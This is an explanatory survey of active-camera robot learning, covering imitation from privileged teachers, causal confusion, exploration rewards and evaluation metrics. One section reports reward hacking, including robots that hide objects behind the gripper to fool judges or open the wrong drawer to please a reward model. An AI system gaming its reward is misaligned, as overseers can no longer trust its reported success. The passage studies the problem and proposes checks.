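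On a real humanoid, SaPaVe averaged 85% on four tasks with hidden or out-of-view objects. Two older VLAs, GR00T N1 and π0, reached 53.75% and 45% after the researchers adapted them to control the camera too. Removing SaPaVe's first stage, in which it practices looking separately, lowered its average to 53.75%, a drop of about 31 points. Using a single output for the camera and arms lowered it to 71.25%, a drop of about 14 points. ActiveScale predicts camera and arm movements together and still improved greatly on its starting model, so separate outputs may be useful but not essential.

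### A teacher who already knows the answer

Demonstrations don't teach a robot to search unless the demonstrator has to search. In the card task, an operator who already knows the colour reaches straight for the correct object. Half of the demonstrations then go left and half go right, even though they all start from the same image of a bare table.

The card's colour is privileged information here. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained to match the teacher's action probabilities will learn

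π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

if its network can represent this policy and training finds the optimum. Here o is everything the student has observed, s is the full state and a is an action. The student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look the same to it. With the bare table in view, it reaches left half the time and right half the time. It never turns its head, because the teacher never did. More demonstrations only bring the student closer to this even split. If training minimises the squared error of the movement instead, the student learns the average movement and reaches between the two objects.

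Weihs and colleagues give another example, in which a goal is at one end of a corridor. Say the student starts ten steps from each end and can see one step ahead. Its teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student's best plan is to walk towards one end and turn back if it sees the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But a student that imitates the teacher sees it go left half the time and right half the time, so it wanders at random until it can see an end. It needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

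One remedy is to keep the teacher from knowing where the objects are. For CoMe-VLA's robot data, an experimenter rearranged the objects out of the operator's sight, and the camera feed appeared in the headset only when the episode began, so the operator had to search. Weihs and colleagues' results support this approach: in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, students learned best from teachers who could see as far as the students could. *Act, Sense, Act* doesn't compare this method with ordinary data collection, though, so its benefit on a real robot is unknown. The human recordings probably have an imitation gap too, since a cook who knows the kitchen will often open the right drawer without searching.

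Even an operator who starts without knowing the answer may have an advantage, because the operator can remember the whole episode, while CoMe-VLA's memory covers five seconds.

If the teacher can't avoid knowing the answer, the student can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, decides how much to rely on each at every step. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measures how far that policy's action probabilities differ from the teacher's. If the difference is d, imitation gets the weight

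w = e^(−αd)

and reinforcement learning gets 1 − w, where α is a setting. At the bare table, the auxiliary policy is split evenly while the teacher is certain, so d = ln 2. With α = 5, the weight on imitation is then only 1/32. The student learns mostly from reward and can discover that looking at the card pays off. Once the card is in view, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher's action, and the student goes back to imitation.

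Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on 13 simulated tasks. In one, an agent chose among four doors. One door opened with a fixed code and gave a reward of 1. The other three needed no code, but one hid a reward of 2 and the other two each hid a penalty of 2. Only the teacher knew which door hid the reward of 2. Agents trained by imitation earned −0.59, those trained by reinforcement learning earned 0, and those trained with ADVISOR earned 1, the most an agent can expect without the teacher's knowledge.

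Two other tasks used realistic 3D buildings, where the camera moved with the agent's body. When the agent had to reach a given location, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When it had to find a type of object, ADVISOR learned faster but finished at 29.9%, slightly below reinforcement learning at 31.6%. The researchers left robot manipulation to future work.

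### A student that relies on the wrong cue

A student can also fail when it sees everything the teacher sees, like the car described earlier that kept braking because it had just braked. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can learn to brake only when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road and drives better.

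De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion. The policy bases its action on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. To test this, they gave imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in Atari games as a small number on the screen. The imitators predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, adding the number made their predictions more accurate but their play worse. The researchers also cite a driving study in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

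A robot with an active camera has many such cues, because its view and posture both result from its earlier actions. In the card task, the operator's head always points at the card when the reach begins, so a policy could learn to reach whenever its neck is at that angle. It could also learn to keep moving whichever arm is already forward. If a small error then moves the left arm while the card is green, the robot will keep moving that arm and lift the wrong object.

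Hiding the robot's posture from the policy would remove these cues, but a policy with little memory may need the arm's position as a reminder of the card's colour.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs the policy should use:

1. Compress each observation into a set of separate features.
2. Train one network to imitate the expert while randomly switching features off.
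3. Run the network with different features switched off and record the total reward each time.
4. Estimate from these results how much each feature helps, and keep the useful ones.

With 30 features there are over a billion combinations, so the method assumes that the features' effects simply add up. In two control tasks, it found the correct features after tens of trial runs. In Pong, it removed the damage from the extra number. It works much worse when the features mix useful and misleading information, and the researchers tested it only in simple settings where they had added the misleading cue themselves.

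Other remedies avoid the trial runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action, which allows a simpler method that needs only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) rely on being able to choose how each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influenced the expert. They applied it to balancing a pole and to a simple reaching arm. For the card task, demonstrations could similarly start with the neck and arms in varied positions unrelated to the card's colour.

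None of these studies used a camera that the policy could aim independently. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or labor-intensive expert corrections as in DAgger, and no one has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper also describes newer cases, including general-purpose robot policies that associate actions with particular camera viewpoints and ignore the instruction.

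*Act, Sense, Act* reports that, with an active camera, two of the comparison policies tended to turn the head the same way regardless of where the target was, and π0.5 sometimes looked one way while reaching the other. The paper doesn't establish the cause. Remembering recent postures helped CoMe-VLA, the paper's own policy. It succeeded 40.7% of the time with no memory, 52.7% when it remembered only images, 61.3% when it remembered only postures, and 83.3% with both.

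Even with these averages, the robot could be relying on a shortcut that usually works. A direct test would separate the cue from the scene, for example by starting the robot with its left arm slightly forward and showing it a green card.

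## What goes wrong when looking is learned from reward?

In the card task, looking at the card earns the agent nothing unless it also uses the card's colour, and it can't use the colour without looking. This makes both behaviours hard to learn from reward alone.

Let p be the chance that the robot looks, and q the chance that it uses the colour once it has seen it. Otherwise it guesses. Lifting the correct object earns 1, a look subtracts 0.05, and for simplicity the camera never misreads the card. The expected payoff is

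J = 0.5 + 0.5pq − 0.05p

A robot that always looks and always uses the card earns 0.95, while one that never looks earns 0.5. The payoff changes with p at a rate of 0.5q − 0.05, so increasing p raises it only if q is above 0.1. The payoff changes with q at a rate of 0.5p, so increasing q has no effect if the robot never looks.

An untrained robot might glance at the card by accident in 5% of episodes and ignore its colour, so p = 0.05 and q = 0. Suppose training adjusts both numbers in proportion to these rates. At first, looking only lowers the payoff, so p falls. Because the robot rarely looks, q rises slowly and has reached only about 0.013 when p reaches zero. Then q stops changing too. The robot guesses from then on, and no small change to p, q or both would raise its payoff.

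In this model, training ends that way whenever p + q starts below 0.1. If p starts at 0.2, it dips to 0.17 while q climbs past 0.1, and then both rise. Random exploration also keeps the robot from permanently giving up looking. But if the robot looks in only 1% of episodes, q takes about 20 times as long to reach 0.1 as p took to collapse.

### Learning to use the answer first

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Its agents explore an unfamiliar environment for one episode and must perform a task there in a later one. In one test, a sign behind a barrier in a simulated 3D room shows the word "blue", "red" or "green". The agent has to walk round the barrier, read the sign and later collect an object of that colour. The reward is 1 for the right object, -1 for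 a wrong one and 0 for collecting nothing. Agents that learned to explore from the later reward alone never learned to read the sign. They avoided all the objects and received a reward close to 0.

The researchers' own method, DREAM, labels each training environment with an arbitrary number and trains exploration separately:

1. A network turns the number into a code, and a task policy learns to earn reward using that code. A penalty on the information in the code removes details that don't help.
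2. An exploration policy learns to collect observations from which a decoder network can predict the code.
3. In a new environment, where the number is unavailable or uninformative, the decoder works out the code from what the agent saw while exploring.

Each exploratory step earns

r = log D(z | hₜ₊₁) − log D(z | hₜ) − c

where z is the code, D is the probability the decoder gives it, h is the history so far and c is a small penalty per step. This is the information gain about the code, minus the penalty.

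If the number identified the card's colour, the robot could learn which object to lift before ever looking at the card. Once the decoder could identify the colour from a look, each look would earn a reward of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), even if the arms then lifted the wrong object. The decoder still needs some looks to learn from, but it can learn from each one whichever object the arms lift.

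DREAM was the only method tested that learned to read the sign. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with discrete actions, DREAM needs fewer attempts than a standard method by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. In a grid world with useful and useless buses, a version of DREAM without the information penalty wasted its exploration on the useless ones.

These tests are small and now old, and the sign test had only three environments. Exploration also had a separate episode, so it did not take time from the task. In the card task, someone would have to label every training episode with a number that depended on the colour, which is easy in a simulator but takes extra sensors or work in a real room.

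### A separate policy for the camera

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, kept looking and acting in the same episode but gave them separate policies, which shared an image encoder. Both policies learned from the task reward plus a penalty for unhelpful views. To calculate the penalty, another network examined two consecutive images and tried to infer which motor action had come between them:

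r = −(1 − P(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁))

The penalty is zero if the network assigns the correct action a probability of 1, and close to −1 if it assigns that action a probability near zero.

The researchers tested their method, SUGARL, on 26 Atari games in which the agent saw only part of the screen and chose which part. With a 50-by-50-pixel window on an 84-by-84-pixel screen, the agent scored 0.805, where 1 is the score of a standard agent that saw the whole screen. Without the penalty it scored 0.421, and an agent with a randomly placed window scored 0.367. The task reward alone therefore taught the agent little about where to look.

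SUGARL also beat a single policy that chose camera and arm movements together from task reward alone. On a simulated door-opening task, the best version of SUGARL scored 291.0 and the single policy scored 22.8. But on a block-lifting task, a robot with a camera attached to its hand scored 233.9, while no version of SUGARL exceeded 107.2.

The penalty would probably not solve the card task. Until the robot responds to the card, the card's colour doesn't help predict how the arm will move, so a view of the arm would incur a smaller penalty than a view of the card. An agent could also avoid the penalty by always making the same movement, because the network could then predict the action from any image. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge that the reward accounts only for the agent's own actions, and suggest adding an incentive to gather new information.

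### An eye that learns from the hand's errors

A robot can learn from demonstrations how to move its hand when it has a good view, which leaves only looking to be learned from reward. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eye, Robot* with a camera that rotates on a motorised mount at the base of a robot arm. They recorded 100 to 500 demonstrations per task with a 360-degree camera in place of the rotating one. The demonstrations don't specify where to look, but a program can use the recordings to produce the view in any direction at any moment, so the robot can practise looking while the recorded arm movements play.

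The hand learns by behaviour cloning from the views the eye chooses. The eye learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the hand's predicted path is to the demonstrated one. In the payoff model, the hand now learns the correct movement directly from every useful look, so q can rise quickly. The eye also gets a reward at every step, rather than only when the task succeeds. Each training episode begins with a 30-frame pause, during which the eye can search before the hand has to act.

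The eye learned to sweep back and forth in search of a towel, then turn towards a bucket once the hand had grasped it. In another task, the robot had to put an eraser on a shelf that a person moved after the grasp. The policy using the eye succeeded in every trial, while a policy with a wrist camera succeeded in 10%. When the shelf stayed still and the robot also had to pick up the eraser, the wrist-camera policy succeeded in 100% of trials and the policy using the eye in 60%.

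The eye and hand still depended on each other during training, and training converged much more slowly than behaviour cloning alone. An untrained eye looks in the wrong places and gives the hand poor images to learn from. Success on the towel task rose from 62% to 72% when the eye was first trained to find objects, but each figure has an uncertainty of 13 or 14 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

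The robot also learned a shortcut that Kerr and colleagues call "blind grasping". Sometimes the eye looked left and saw no towel, and the hand then grasped at an average position on the right. The demonstrations contained few towels near the edges of the workspace, so this guess worked well in simulation, but it failed on the real robot.

### A critic with extra sensors

Privileged information creates an imitation gap when a teacher acts on it, but a critic can use it more safely. A critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and only training requires it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, train a policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the critic rates highly. Their method, AAWR, maximises the average of

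exp(A(s, z, a) / β) × log π(a | z)

Here z summarises what the policy has observed, s is the privileged state, and β controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. The advantage A is the critic's estimate of how much more reward action a brings than the usual behaviour in that situation. The policy never receives s. Hu and colleagues prove that this is the right objective for improving a policy under partial observability, and that a critic without s generally gives a different result.

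In a simulated task of finding and picking up an object, a policy trained to imitate a privileged expert stalled at 80% success, while AAWR reached 100% by learning to scan the workspace. The expert always went straight to the object. Its student learned to approach the middle of the workspace and failed because it missed objects in corners outside the camera's view.

However, a privileged critic does not remove the trap in the payoff model. Even a critic that is given the card's colour has to estimate the reward this particular policy will receive, so a look is still worth 0.5q − 0.05 on average. The critic can make that estimate more accurate, but looking is still worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.1. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on real robots, demonstrations provided initial examples of searching, and the robots were rewarded directly for bringing the object into view.

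In four of these experiments, a robot with a wrist camera searched cluttered furniture for a toy, then handed control to the VLA π0 to grasp it. The table gives the rate of successful grasps and the average number of steps needed to find and approach the toy:

| Scene | AAWR | Same method, ordinary critic | Behaviour cloning | Scripted search of every hiding place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, toy pineapple | 44%, 37 steps | 0%, 34 steps | 20%, 84 steps | 44%, 105 steps |
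| Bookshelf, toy duck | 44%, 27 steps | 17%, 30 steps | 17%, 23 steps | 22%, 107 steps |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 40%, 46 steps | 10%, 38 steps | 15%, 125 steps | 45%, 183 steps |
| Two bookshelves and cabinet | 50%, 43 steps | 40%, 67 steps | 15%, 77 steps | 30%, 297 steps |

Each figure comes from only about 18 trials, so the smaller differences mean little. The privileged critic helped in every scene, and the main advantage over the scripted search was speed. Good demonstrations also mattered. The last row comes from 50 recordings by one expert. With 195 recordings that were more varied and came from four operators, AAWR succeeded in only 20% of trials and took 121 steps.

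### Paying for information

Designers can also reward the look itself. If each look earns a bonus b, looking is worthwhile whenever 0.5q + b is greater than 0.05. A bonus of 0.06 would keep the robot looking even at q = 0, which gives q time to grow. But the bonus has to depend on whether the look is useful.

A common bonus, often called curiosity, is the error that the agent's model makes in predicting the next observation. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents never found the goal without the bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with the bonus. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically because changing the channel kept producing images the model could not predict, though some agents still learned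 to reach the goal after long training.

The study points out that partial observability can cause the same problem without any randomness. An active camera seems especially prone to it. If the contents of a room change between episodes, a model without memory cannot predict what will appear each time the head turns, so the robot could keep earning the bonus by turning its head back and forth between two motionless scenes.

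Researchers have known about this "noisy TV" problem since the early 1990s, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) proposed a method meant to ignore anything irrelevant to the agent, such as leaves moving in a breeze. The method fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV, since the noise then depends on the agent's actions.

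An older solution, from 1991, rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared the two bonuses in a grid world where half the cells showed random patterns. With the original prediction-error bonus, the model's error on the predictable half was still 7.11 after 35,000 steps, about as high as the unavoidable error on the random half. With the 1991 bonus, it was 2.94.

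Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and reward the difference:

r = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

Both versions predict static on a screen equally badly, so watching it earns almost no reward. In noisy environments, agents trained with this reward explored more of a maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier methods.

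This bonus rewards learning how the world works, not finding out its current state. Once the model has learned that half the cards are red, seeing another card doesn't improve it, and the bonus disappears. But the robot still needs to see the card in every new episode. The bonus would have to last until q passed 0.1 and the task reward could take over.

### The dark room

Rewarding predictability has the opposite problem, since a robot could then avoid surprise by keeping its camera on the bare table. Philosophers and neuroscientists discuss a similar objection to the free-energy principle, a theory that living things act to keep their long-term surprise low. The objection is that, if the theory were true, living things would find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes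 that, since living things are not much drawn to dark rooms, perception and action must have some further purpose.

The usual reply is that surprise is relative to the agent's own model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the overall unpredictability of an agent's states, from H[S | m], their unpredictability given its model m. Evolution and experience have given people a model in which they are fed and hydrated, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them very much. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in one. In that paper, agents choose actions by their expected free energy, which accounts for their preferences and the information they could gain.

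Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent entering the room would be "optimistic" in the same sense, because it would expect the room to suit it.

The reply based on the agent's model answers the objection, but it depends mostly on the agent's built-in expectations. A robot at the card table would look up only if its designers had given it something like an expectation of holding the correct object. That expectation would play the same role as a task reward.

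Minimising surprise can produce useful behaviour by itself when the surroundings are unstable. *SMiRL* (2019) trained agents this way in environments where they had to act to keep them stable. According to the paper, the result depends strongly on which observations count towards surprise. An agent with an active camera might reduce its surprise by looking away from whatever was unstable.

### Changing the view to raise the reward

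When an agent's reward depends on what a sensor shows, it can get more reward by looking away. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step in which its view is clean, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If cleaning takes 30 steps, the robot gets 70 by cleaning the room and 99 by spending the first step turning to face a blank wall.

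That was a thought experiment, but Christiano and colleagues observed a real case in 2017, when they trained agents using people's judgements of short video clips. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The camera did not move, but the robot could still control what the judges saw.

Reward models that score camera images now often replace human judges. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own check of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin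 of error. On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

The robot in this study acted on the wrong object and did not interfere with the view, but the same explanation could apply to both kinds of failure. If training penalises departures from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each kind of attempt by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace, even if it scores no better than success. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, while most other failures do not. A view in which the gripper hides the object could also become more common if it scored better than a visible failure and the initial policy sometimes produced it.

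Luo and colleagues therefore suggest running the initial policy before training, grouping its attempts by what really happened, and comparing the groups' scores. This check made correct predictions in all nine of their studies. For an active camera, it would make sense to add a group for attempts in which the target left the view.

They also repaired the reward by redrawing the images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, then scoring them again. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. This repair would not stop a robot from hiding the target, because it restores the other objects but not the camera's view.

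Hu and colleagues calculated their search reward from the same wrist camera that the policy moved. The reward was high when the toy looked large and well placed in the image, so turning away gained little, but a false detection could score as high as a real one. Their heuristic flagged likely detection errors in 69% of the recorded episodes for the toy duck. The policy still learned to search well, perhaps because it trained only on existing recordings and could not try new views that might produce more errors. If it continued to learn by trial and error, it might learn to return to views that cause false detections. Calculating the reward from a separate fixed camera would make this harder, although the robot could still block that camera with its gripper.

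## How can agents be compared when each sees different data?

A researcher can test two image classifiers on the same photographs, but can't test two robots at the card table on the same recorded images, because each robot's movements determine what it sees. Suppose the operator in a recording turned the neck right, saw the card and lifted an object. A robot that would have turned left first needs the image from the left, which the recording doesn't contain. The researcher can check only whether the robot would have copied the operator's movement. This check penalises a different but equally good search, and it doesn't show what the robot would do after a mistake.

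Reweighting the recordings can help a little. Suppose policy B recorded 100 episodes. It looked at the card in 10 and succeeded in 9 of those. In the other 90 it guessed, and succeeded in 45. Policy A looks in 90% of episodes and otherwise behaves the same, so the researcher gives each looking episode a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of 1/9. The estimated success rate for A is (9 × 9 + 45/9) / 100 = 86%. This estimate is sensible, but 81 of the 86 points come from nine episodes. If the policies differ at several steps, the weights multiply and a few episodes can determine the whole estimate.

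Other recordings, such as Kerr and colleagues' 360-degree videos and the linked photographs in *Seeking in Space*, include many views, so an agent can choose where to look. But the agent can't change the recorded scene, for example by pushing a bowl aside. Testing looking and acting together requires closed-loop evaluation, in which the policy acts and receives the observations that result from its actions.

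### The dispute over driving scores

Researchers working on self-driving cars argued for years about how to compare agents that see different data. In their open-loop tests, a planner receives data from a recorded drive and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds, but the car never follows that path. The score is usually the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. *NuPlan* (2021) points out that such a test cannot show how other drivers would have responded, even though the decision to finish overtaking or pull back depends on what they do.

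Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed that the score could be misleading. They trained a small network with no camera input, using 21 numbers that described the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and whether to turn or go straight. On nuScenes, a collection of drives mainly from Boston and Singapore, its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two planners that used cameras. The small network did well because most of the recorded driving was nearly straight, so the car's current motion largely predicted its path over the next three seconds.

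The collision scores were not much better as a test. The blind network's rate was 0.19% and VAD's was 0.14%, a difference of two or three examples out of 4,819. The grid used to detect collisions was also so coarse that the method reported them on about 2% of the human drivers' actual paths, although none had occurred. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planners with cameras also relied mostly on the car's own motion when they received it as an input.

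The ranking reversed in closed-loop testing on Bench2Drive, a simulated test with 220 short routes. Its driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the blind network scored 18.05 and completed no route successfully, while VAD scored 42.35 and UniAD 45.81. But the two tests also used different driving situations. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports that the blind network did badly even in an open-loop test on Bench2Drive data, with an error of over 5 metres after three seconds, so harder situations would have exposed much of its weakness without a closed-loop test.

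*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison because it ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on one benchmark. Learned planners did best in the open-loop test, but a simple rule-based planner did best in the closed-loop test. The simulated traffic followed rules similar to that planner's, which may have given it an unfair advantage. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) illustrates both rankings with one scene. The rule-based planner stayed on the centre line of its lane and scored badly because its path differed from the human driver's. A learned planner began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second of simulated driving and eventually left the road.

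Better open-loop metrics agree more closely with closed-loop results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first compared the distance error of seven planners with their closed-loop scores. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures they list give −0.14. A perfect predictor would give −1. They then found a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners between closed-loop scores and scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop test that checks a four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress.

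One planner, SafeDrive, still fell from third place in NAVSIM to fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, but their data don't support this well. SafeDrive had a higher progress score than both planners that overtook it, and the closed-loop scoring counts slow driving separately. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence and also running at least one closed-loop test.

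An active camera makes the problem worse. A car that stays near the recorded route would see roughly the recorded images, but an agent that turns its head the other way would see none of them.

### Pairing an active camera with a fixed one

A closed-loop test shows which robot succeeded more often, but the reason could be its camera, its arms or its training data. TAVIS tries to isolate the camera's effect. Spigler recorded each demonstration with the head camera and the fixed camera at the same time, then trained two policies on the same recordings. One policy receives the head camera's images and controls the neck, while the other receives the fixed camera's images and the neck stays still. Both also receive images from the two wrist cameras.

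The fixed camera's 120-degree field of view covers the whole workspace, so the comparison tests whether moving the camera helps even when a stationary one could see everything. *ActiveArena* instead removed the head and torso controls from its best policy, in a 180-degree workspace that no single view covers. The policy then failed almost every time. This shows that the tasks require a moving camera, but not that a moving camera is better than a well-placed fixed one.

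As with Vision in Action, the shared demonstrations could put the fixed-camera policy at a disadvantage, because the operator worked through the head camera. To check, Spigler collected new demonstrations of the signal-light task from an operator who used only the fixed camera. A fixed-camera policy trained on these succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the one trained on the shared demonstrations, so the shared demonstrations did not seem to hurt it. However, the check covered only one task and one training run per policy, and results on that task varied greatly between runs in another experiment.

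### How much did moving the camera reveal?

A robot can also regain sight of a target because the target moved, or because its own arm got out of the way. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering the View*, introduced a measure that excludes such changes. In their simulated benchmark, BAVO-Bench, a thin panel suddenly blocks the active camera's view of something the robot needs to see. The simulator then calculates how much of the target is visible from camera pose C when the robot and objects are in state x:

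V(C, x) = target pixels visible with the panel / target pixels visible without the panel

If the target would be out of view even without the panel, V is zero. The camera-attributable visibility gain compares the camera's actual pose with the pose it had when the panel appeared, at time τ:

CVG = (1/H) × Σₕ [ V(C_{τ+h}, x_{τ+h}) − V(C_τ, x_{τ+h}) ]

The sum runs from h = 0 to H − 1, where H is 60 steps (2.4 seconds). Both terms use the same state of the scene, so any movement of the objects affects both.

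Suppose a panel completely hides the coloured card. At the first step, the camera has not moved, so both terms are 0 and the difference is 0. By the second step, the camera has moved sideways and sees 60% of the card, but the robot's hand has also nudged the card, so a frozen camera would have seen 20%. The difference is 40 percentage points, and the gain over the two steps is (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 percentage points. Simply comparing the views before and after would have attributed all 60 points to the camera's movement.

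A high gain doesn't guarantee a useful view. The formula divides by the number of card pixels that would be visible from the same place without the panel, so a distant camera that captures the whole card in a few pixels scores as well as one that captures it close up. The measure also needs a simulator that can render the same moment from two camera poses, with and without the panel.

Luo and colleagues found that policies with similar visibility gains can have very different success rates. When panels appeared at unexpected times, the VLA π0.5 had a visibility gain of 34.4%, and their own policy, A-FAR, had 34.8%. But π0.5 completed only 4.0% of the tasks, while A-FAR completed 20.3%. In a block-stacking task, A-FAR's success rate was zero, which doesn't show that it had a visibility gain of 33.5% and completed 32% of the task's five milestones on average.

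The combined score is the success rate multiplied by the visibility gain. It can't show whether the better views led to the successes, because it would be the same if all the visibility gain had come from failed attempts.

### Where did the attempt go wrong?

*ActiveArena* sorts each failed attempt into one of three groups. In a "discovery miss", the robot never saw all the objects it needed. In a "context omission", it had seen them all, but its final observation was missing at least one. In a "context retained" failure, the final observation included them all.

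The paper gives each group as a share of failures, which makes policies with different success rates hard to compare. Multiplying by each policy's failure rate gives the share of all attempts, shown here for the familiar test scenes:

| Policy | Succeeded | Never saw everything | Saw everything, but not at the end | Failed with everything in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without camera control | 0.3% | 96.0% | 0% | 3.7% |
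| π0.5 (no memory) | 16.9% | 17.4% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| MemER (selected past images) | 35.3% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 49.8% |
| ActiveArena-OFT (best policy, up to 12 past images) | 63.0% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 33.9% |

The best policy had everything in view much more often than π0.5. If successes are counted as cases with everything in view, it failed in about 35% of those cases, compared with about 65% for π0.5. Failures with everything in view make up 92% of the best policy's failures and 38% of π0.5's, but they are a nearly equal share of each policy's attempts. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the best policy is worse at using what it sees.

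The groups are less precise than their names suggest. An object counts as visible if at least 40% of its bounding box is in the image and unobstructed. By that rule, a can would count as visible even if its label faced away, although some tasks require the robot to read a date on the back. A "context retained" failure doesn't show whether the robot misunderstood the image or dropped the object.

### Does the robot look before it reaches?

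People usually look at an object before their hand reaches it. Spigler cites studies in which the eyes led the hand by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. If a robot does the same, a bystander can see what it is about to grasp and perhaps intervene. Success rates don't measure whether a robot looks early, because a robot that looks late can still lift the right object.

TAVIS measures it as gaze-action lead time:

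GALT = time the gripper closes − time the head reaches its final position before the grasp

A positive value means the robot looked first. The program finds both times from the commands to the neck, arms and grippers, so it would also work on a real robot. Its results are not directly comparable with the human figures, because these robots have no movable eyes. During the demonstrations, a marker in the headset kept the operator's eyes still, so the operator could look around only by moving their head.

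The operator's head led the grasp by about 2.1 to 2.6 seconds. Policies trained only by imitation reproduced this timing, with overall medians within about 0.18 seconds of the demonstrations. The largest difference was about 0.45 seconds, in a shelf-searching task. When the robot's head arrived, its camera pointed a median of 7.5 degrees away from the target, compared with 52 degrees at the start. The target was the object nearest the centre of view in 81% of cases, compared with 34% by chance.

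The π0 policies moved their heads much less smoothly than the operator did. At the same sampling rate and on the same tasks, the operator made about three head movements per episode, each of 34 to 37 degrees, while the policies made 12 to 14 of about 12 degrees. The policies' heads also travelled about 1.5 times as far in total. The jerks came from action chunks. Each chunk lasted eight steps, and between 37% and 72% of head movements began at the same step of the chunk, compared with 12.5% if they were spread evenly. *ActiveArena* found similar jumps in its robot's torso. Giving its policy the robot's joint positions reduced the average jump between chunks from 4.55 to 0.65 degrees.

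Lead time counts only successful attempts, so failures caused by looking too late would not lower a robot's score. It also depends on how close the head must be to its final position to count as having arrived. When Spigler halved or doubled that margin, the median for different sets of episodes ranged from 1.5 to 3.0 seconds, so researchers should compare lead times only at the same setting. They also shouldn't use lead time as a training reward, since a robot could earn that reward with any jerky head movement before a grasp.

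### How many trials are enough?

Real robots are slow to test, so many results come from 10 or 20 trials. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n trials, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Seven successes in ten trials give an interval of about 40% to 89%.

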